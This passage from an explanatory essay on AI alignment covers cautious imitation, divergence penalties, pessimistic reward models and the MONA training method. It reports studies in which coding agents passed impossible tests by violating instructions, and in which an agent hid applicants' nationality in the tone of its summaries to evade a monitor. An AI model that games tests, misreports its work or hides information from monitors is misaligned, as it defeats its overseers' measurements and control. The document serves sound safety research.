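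The guarantee holds because the cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns it. If the correct model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. A KL budget measured from the imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same budget measured from the person. Designers can make the chance of excluding the correct model as small as they like by keeping less likely models too, but the imitator will then ask for help more often.

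This closes the gap between the imitation and the person, but a budget for departing from her behavior can still make her rare actions much more likely. If she would do something disastrous once in 22,000 occasions, a 10-nat budget may be enough to make it certain that the system does it.

The system asks questions less often over time, because the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum. This limit is loose, since a probability that falls as 1/t^0.34, where t is the number of steps so far, would satisfy it and still produce about 14,000 questions in the first million steps.

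The exact method takes far too much computation, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. They thought an ensemble of models might be a step towards one, but were reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. They also expected the method to limit how far a system can surpass people, and described what it offers as "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

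### A pessimist with a mentor

The cautious imitator adapts an idea from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). That paper describes an agent that is cautious about how the world works, whereas the imitator is cautious about what a person would do. The agent assigns a probability to each of many models of the world, then selects the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95 per cent. It then picks the plan whose worst expected reward among those models is highest.

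Suppose the agent has three models, with probabilities of 60, 36 and 4 per cent. A familiar plan earns 0.6 in all of them. A new plan earns 0.9 in the first, 0.8 in the second and 0 in the third. If the agent must cover 95 per cent of its belief, it considers only the first two models and chooses the new plan. If it must cover 97 per cent, it also considers the third and chooses the familiar plan.

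An agent this cautious would learn little by itself, so a mentor, either a person or a trusted program, can choose actions for it. At each step, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would earn. It lets the mentor act if that estimate exceeds the agent's worst-case forecast of its own reward by more than a random margin, or if that forecast is zero.

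Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability that it will ask the mentor approaches zero. Their main safety theorem covers any event that has never happened before and isn't too complex to detect. Designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that, with a probability as close to 1 as they like, it will never be the first to cause such an event. They don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

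The proof uses the same fact that weakens the KL penalty, but here an unlikely hypothesis that a reward maximiser could exploit makes the agent cautious. For the true model of the world, there is another model that makes identical predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence can distinguish the two before the event, so the second model keeps a fixed fraction of the true model's probability. A pessimistic enough agent therefore always considers it, and any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero. The agent picks another plan or hands over to the mentor.

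The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose the true model starts with a probability of 1 per cent and its twin is a million times less likely. To be 99 per cent sure of never causing the event, the agent must consider models that together account for all but a ten-billionth of its belief. Having the mentor make every decision for a long initial period would help by raising the true model's probability before the agent takes over.

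The theorems also assume that the agent's models include the true world and the mentor's actual policy, and that its rewards stay above a positive minimum. They don't cover events the mentor causes, so designers must trust the mentor to avoid catastrophes. This is easier than recognising every dangerous plan, which people might fail to do for a system far more capable than they are.

The agent has three serious practical drawbacks. Nobody can compute it except with very simple sets of models. The mentor must always be available, because the probability that the agent asks the mentor approaches zero but never reaches it, and Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor. Its performance is also tied to what the mentor does, since with enough pessimism it almost certainly never takes an action the mentor would never take.

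The agent can still do better than its mentor by choosing well among familiar actions. In one example, choosing heads earns a reward of 1 and choosing tails earns a half. The mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, while the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. But the twin argument applies to beneficial events as well as harmful ones. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid every unprecedented disaster of a given complexity would also avoid causing a medical breakthrough that was just as new and no harder to describe.

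### Penalising unfamiliar states

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) keeps the usual method but replaces the penalty. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as people drive normally. But a system that maximises average speed blocks the slip roads, so motorway traffic flows freely while the cars waiting to join never move.

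Their penalty uses chi-squared divergence. To calculate it, divide the new policy's probability of each behaviour by the old policy's, average this ratio over what the new policy does, and subtract 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so it grows far more slowly as rare behaviour becomes more likely. Making a one-in-22,000 behaviour certain gives a KL divergence of 10 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 22,000. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the policy that made a one-in-a-billion error one time in a hundred had a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

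They measure divergence over the states a system reaches as well as over its actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy favoured saving money on insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

If ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and the new policy does only things the base policy sometimes does, they prove that

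true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ

with each gain measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the proxy has gained 1.5. If χ² is 4, the true reward has risen by at least 0.375. If χ² is 9, it may have fallen by 0.375. Designers can therefore use the formula to check whether a particular system has improved, though it doesn't ensure that training will find an improvement.

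The experiments compared penalties in five environments. The figures are median true rewards over five runs, with the best strength for each penalty:

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
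| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The new penalty did better than the usual one in every setting, and by a wide margin in glucose control. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalising states and penalising actions are equivalent, so the new penalty's small gain there comes only from using chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction to matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

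The best strength for each penalty depended on the true reward, which designers normally can't measure, although the new penalty worked over a wider range of strengths. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on states alone did better than the new penalty, reaching −10.24. That is still far below −2.65, probably because any policy close to the base policy would have been much worse than the best one.

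Chi-squared would also penalise the theorem's late switch to maximising far more heavily. If a behaviour has a probability of 2^−200 under the imitation, making it certain gives a KL divergence of 139 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 10^60. This sensitivity to rare behaviour also makes the penalty restrictive for a far more capable system. If one human attempt in a million solves a problem, a system that always solves it has a chi-squared divergence of about a million, whether its solution is excellent or a trick.

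### Pessimism about learned rewards

Recent work on preference learning makes the reward cautious, which may reduce the need to stay near the base policy. Hahami and colleagues treat an answer's reward as uncertain and imagine an adversary who can shift it towards worse values, at a price in KL divergence. If the adversary's price is β, the same as the penalty on the policy, the reward to use is

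−β · log E[e^(−r/β)]

The discounted reward approaches the mean when β is very large and the lowest plausible value as β approaches zero. For normally distributed uncertainty with variance σ², it is the mean minus σ²/(2β). Coste and colleagues compared these three rules for combining reward models. In the earlier example with five reward models, the answer that only one model overrated scores 1.58 with β = 5, which is above the other answer's 1.5, but only 1.22 with β = 1. Developers should discount uncertain rewards more heavily when they hold a system less tightly to its base policy.

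The paper has no experiments, and the formula works only if the stated uncertainty matches the reward model's actual error. With five models, the variance estimate is typically off by about 71 per cent.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies worst-case scoring to methods that train a policy directly from comparisons, and keeps the KL penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose internal features are unusual for the base policy, and shows that this amounts to pessimism if the reward is a linear function of those features.

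Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, remove the KL penalty. They repeatedly use best-of-n sampling to find the answers their reward model scores highest, then train the model to lower those scores relative to ordinary answers while still predicting the human comparisons. This lowers the scores of overrated answers unless the comparisons support them. On a standard summarisation task, best-of-n sampling with the new reward model beat human-written summaries 39.2 per cent of the time, up from 32.0 per cent with the original. A policy trained on it without any KL penalty also performed well, despite moving far from the base policy.

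Departing from human imitation is therefore not harmful in itself, and penalising it can exclude good behaviour along with bad. But Xu and colleagues guarantee only that their method does about as well as policies whose answers the comparison data cover. If a plan is unlike anything people have compared, the data can't show whether it scores low because it is bad or only because the method is cautious.

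## Scoring outcomes or approving each step

Programming seems to avoid the problem of unreliable human ratings, because a developer can run a program and see whether it works. Developers use such checks to train coding agents, language models that read code, edit files and run commands. The agent gets a task description, and its reward depends on whether its code passes a set of tests. Nobody has to judge the answer, and there is no reward model to overoptimise.

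But the score is still a proxy. A test suite is an outcome-based objective, and it checks only a limited number of cases in a program that may have to handle millions. An agent can therefore get full marks by reward hacking, or scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Developers could instead reward each step according to whether an overseer thinks it is a good idea, without waiting for the result.

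### Tests that no honest program can pass

When an agent passes its tests, it is often hard to tell whether it cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making honest success impossible. The researchers took tasks from two standard coding benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the correct output for one input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. In other tasks, the tests require both the right answer and a wrong one. The researchers told the agents to put the instructions ahead of the tests and not to modify the tests, so any agent that passed had almost certainly violated the instructions.

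GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks with one wrong test when they came from SWE-bench, where agents repair large existing programs. It passed only 2.9 per cent when they came from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained puzzles. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, the cheating rates depended heavily on the set-up:

| Model | Strict instructions | Looser instructions | Strict instructions and a way to stop and ask for a human |
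|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 66% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 55% | a much smaller drop |
| o3 | 49% | not reported | 12% |

Wording mattered even more on the puzzles. Under the loosest instructions, which asked the agent to follow the specification and also to pass every test, GPT-5 cheated on 92 per cent of the puzzles with contradictory tests. When the instructions told it to stop and explain any faulty test, the rate fell to 1 per cent, while o3's fell only to 33 per cent. Some of GPT-5's cheating under the loosest instructions may reflect how it resolved conflicting orders, but this explanation is much weaker under the strict instructions.

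Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but it also made the agents worse at the original tasks. Two Claude models that read the agents' transcripts caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on puzzles, but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench tasks, which use realistic code. In one case they missed, an agent wrote code that contradicted its instructions and justified it by saying that the code kept the program compatible with older versions.

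### How cheating distorts a measurement

The problem has persisted in the year or more since these models came out. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

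Counting the cheating attempts as failures, as METR usually does, gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Leaving them out gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

A developer who looked only at the score would have seen the last figure, which is more than twenty times the first. Training on such a score would reward the cheating as if it were skill. OpenAI also told METR about incidents of misbehaviour during its own internal use of the model.

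METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR said this did not change its conclusions.) A falling rate of detected cheating is therefore ambiguous evidence, especially for a system that understands its monitors well.

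### Whether more capable agents cheat more

Alexander Pan and colleagues showed in 2022 that even small errors in a reward can lead reinforcement learning to qualitatively different behaviour, as Heath (2026) notes in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, a paper on a training method explained below. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the problem grows with capability. Any score simplifies what people want, so some bad answers get the same mark as good ones, and a stronger search finds more of those bad answers.

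Recent measurements are more mixed. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Sonnet 3.7. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 per cent of the tasks and Sonnet 4.5 completed 86.2 per cent, and neither used an exploit. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, at 13.9 per cent. A more capable model can therefore cheat less, at least on exploits that the testers know how to recognise.

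*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. The visible tests check each feature of a program separately, while the hidden ones combine features in ways that the instructions already require. For a database, visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows, and a hidden test might do both in one query. Nearly all agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests. The gap between the two scores was smaller for stronger models, but it never disappeared.

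The gap also grew with the size of the task. The smallest gap among the worst tenth of runs rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. The largest gap was 21 points for programs of under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs of over 25,000. Letting agents search for longer did not reliably reduce the gap, and in several cases the worst gaps grew.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. One agent plainly cheated by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But an agent that writes a program whose features don't work together may only be bad at designing large programs. Some of the stronger models' advantage probably comes from ordinary skill rather than greater honesty.

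Difficulty also seems to matter. Gui (2026) reports in *Coding or Cheating?* that nearly every coding model tested tried to obtain answers instead of working them out, mostly on the hardest problems. A more capable agent can solve more problems honestly, so it should have less need to cheat on any fixed set of tasks. But people will give it harder and longer tasks, where checks are weakest. In *ImpossibleBench*, by contrast, agents cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy tasks, perhaps because they understood the code well enough to find a shortcut. Greater capability may therefore reduce an agent's need to cheat while increasing its ability to do so, and which effect is larger depends on how developers train the agent and what tasks they give it.

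### Rewarding steps instead of results

In 2014, Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which choose the action their overseer would approve of most if she considered it. Asked to reduce power cuts, such an agent chooses each next step this way, whereas an ordinary goal-directed agent looks for whatever will bring the number down. An approval-directed agent can still help with long projects, because its overseer will approve of steps that she expects to be useful later. But it relies on her foresight, so it has no reason to follow a plan whose steps make no sense to her.

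Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and Rohin Shah was the paper's senior author. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, however much later they arrive. The agent learns to choose the action with the highest

immediate reward + expected later rewards

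MONA removes the second term and replaces it with a forecast:

immediate reward + overseer's estimate of how much the action helps later

Training then treats each step as if it were the last. Whatever happens afterwards has no effect on the reward for that step.

Suppose the agent in the power grid example can repair a faulty controller, which would eventually earn it 7 points, or alter the simulator that tests its code, which would earn it 10. The overseer expects the repair to be worth 6. She sees no use in altering the simulator, so she gives that step 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours altering the simulator, by 10 to 7, while MONA favours the repair, by 6 to 0. This holds even if she doesn't recognise that altering the simulator is cheating, because she only needs to see no good reason for it.

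Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this using a causal diagram. They show that an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to influence only the immediate state and the rewards for its current step, whereas an ordinary agent also has an incentive to influence every later state and reward, including any later check on its work.

MONA's one-step view would also help the concert-goer whose assistant kept her in the queue. The assistant had learned a reward of 100 for a day in the queue and 102 for a day at a concert. Those rewards already include what she expects to follow, so adding them up over many days counts the same benefit repeatedly. An assistant that considered only the next day would take her from the queue to the concert, which has the higher reward.

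### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small settings where an agent could gain by preparing a trick in one step and using it later. Both methods used the same rewards in each comparison.

In the first, a language model from Google's Gemini family wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but did not check whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. Its measured reward was lower, but across ten runs of each method it did better on separate, high-quality tests. (The researchers had told the model to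 act as a bad programmer, so that training would have something to improve.)

The second setting used invented loan applications. The decision labelled correct in the data always matched the applicant's nationality, and it matched the sign of their cash flow 70 per cent of the time. The agent first summarised the application, while a monitor penalised any reference to nationality. It then had to accept or reject the applicant using only that summary. The agent earned 1 for choosing the labelled decision and lost 1 otherwise, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3).

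The ordinary agent scored higher than that. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. The monitor detected almost none of this, and its average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without the switch.

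In the third, an agent on a four-by-four grid earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. The designers wanted it to push in one box, after which a camera would end the game. An agent that first blocked the camera with a box could score twice. Heath, an independent researcher, checked the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
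|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA steered exploration away from the trick of blocking the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues started training from an agent that always blocked it, MONA also made the agent unlearn the behavior.

These results are good evidence that the method works when the cheating takes more than one step and doesn't affect the overseer's approval. However, the tasks were short, and the researchers designed each one to contain a particular trick. In the grid, they also calculated the approval from a policy that already did the task perfectly, which nobody would have for a task beyond human ability.

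### What the method gives up

MONA discards every plan the overseer can't follow, including the good ones. If altering the simulator had been a brilliant way to expose a hidden fault, she would still have given it 0. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, and an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it.

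An agent trained with MONA can still surpass its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly estimates how well an expert would do after each action, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. At every step it takes the action that would be best if the expert took over from there, and these small improvements can add up. People can also recognise good steps that they wouldn't have thought of. If the overseer had perfect foresight, MONA would find the best possible policy, but such an overseer would have little need for the agent's help with planning.

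Designers can recover some performance by letting the agent optimise over several steps. In the grid, looking further ahead made up for poor approval, but it also made blocking the camera more common. The relationship isn't always so regular. In one constructed example, an agent earns 91 when it looks one step ahead but loses 91 when it looks two steps ahead. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer judge. They do not recommend it for current systems, whose mistakes they think developers can mostly still detect and correct.

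### When a single step is enough

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming experiment, for example, the agent could have written code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer, and a chatbot can flatter its user in a single reply. The agent also still has an incentive to make its current step look better to the overseer than it is. If the agent can explain its reasons before she rates the step, she can judge more ambitious ideas, but the agent has more opportunities to mislead her.

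Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and far too small to do unacceptable harm on its own. They admit that this could severely limit a strongly superhuman system, and nobody knows how small the steps would have to be. Very small steps can also be hard to judge, as in the earlier example of approving a message bit by bit.

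The approval must also not depend on actual outcomes. This is awkward because the obvious way to improve a forecast is to check it against results. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval of a summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The agent soon learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries again, because this influenced the copy. A panel of expert forecasters could fail in the same way. If they noticed the hidden signal, they might correctly predict a high score and recommend approval without mentioning that the score would come from cheating.

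Heath tested approval from a learned model, which is closer to what developers could use in practice. The best version never blocked the camera but did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. The pilot was small, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original work, so the agent may not have had time to learn. The learned approval also came partly from a model trained to recognise the cheating, which gives up one of MONA's main advantages, that the overseer doesn't need to know what cheating looks like.

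Even with good approval, MONA only removes a reason for training to produce long schemes. Farquhar and colleagues, citing the researcher Richard Ngo, concede that a model's own character might lead it to pursue schemes its training never rewarded. Training may not give an agent the goal its rewards suggest, which can also be a reason for optimism.

### Whether trained systems maximise anything

Alexander Turner, who developed the impact penalty described earlier, objects to the idea that strong optimisation must ruin any imperfect set of values. His counterexample is his own concern for his brother, which surely doesn't match exactly what his brother wants. Yet Turner doesn't expect that becoming far more intelligent would lead him to make his brother's life terrible, and he thinks any argument that implies it would is flawed.

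Turner thinks the argument wrongly assumes that an agent rates an enormous number of plans and carries out the top-rated one. He wouldn't choose that way, because he knows that the top plan would probably be one he had misjudged. A trained network needn't choose that way either. Its training leaves it with habits and concerns that affect which plans it considers, and it may never look for the strange plan that its values overrate.

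One reply is that evolution built people to care about their relatives, and that people search too weakly to find the worst errors in their own values. Turner answers that this explains where the concern came from but not why it still works in a modern world so different from the one that shaped it. His example shows that imperfect care can survive a large change of circumstances. It is weaker evidence about a large increase in capability, because no one has seen a person become vastly more intelligent and his confidence in what he would do rests on introspection.

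Some experiments support Turner's view of trained networks. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin that had earned all its rewards. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so training rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still didn't mention it and kept hiding it in the tone of its summaries. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality, so training had few mentions to reinforce. GPT-5's fall from 92 per cent to 1 per cent is also hard to explain if the model's goal is simply to pass tests, because a change of wording would not have removed that goal.

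The main reply to Turner is that training selects for high scores whether or not the agent wants them. When cheating scores better and the agent tries it often enough, training makes it more common. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small language models by reinforcement learning and found that cheating began when true performance levelled off or started to fall. The agent that wrote ten identical tests could have learned to exploit its reward without wanting it. Developers can also add a search outside the network, such as best-of-n sampling to pick the program that passes the most tests. The whole system then selects for high scores even if the network doesn't want them.

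More capable agents may also do more of the searching themselves. In the loan setting, the ordinary agent at first wrote slanted summaries that also swayed an untrained copy of the model. Its two steps became coordinated only later in training, so that it read its own hints better than the untrained copy did. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes agents that played ten word games in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often needed several games to discover that they could find the hidden solution, and after using it once they were much more likely to use it again. An agent that plans further and remembers more has more chances to make such discoveries, even if nothing in its training made it a maximiser.

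The evidence supports Turner's claim that training doesn't automatically produce an agent that pursues its score by every available means, but several current agents have learned to cheat and some hid it, so the claim isn't enough to rely on for safety. How much an error in a system's values is amplified seems to depend on how much the whole system searches, including during training and in any selection among its outputs. Turner's argument is strongest for a network that acts from habit and weakest for an agent that compares many plans by their predicted score. Developers who want results that no person could plan have a strong incentive to build the second kind.
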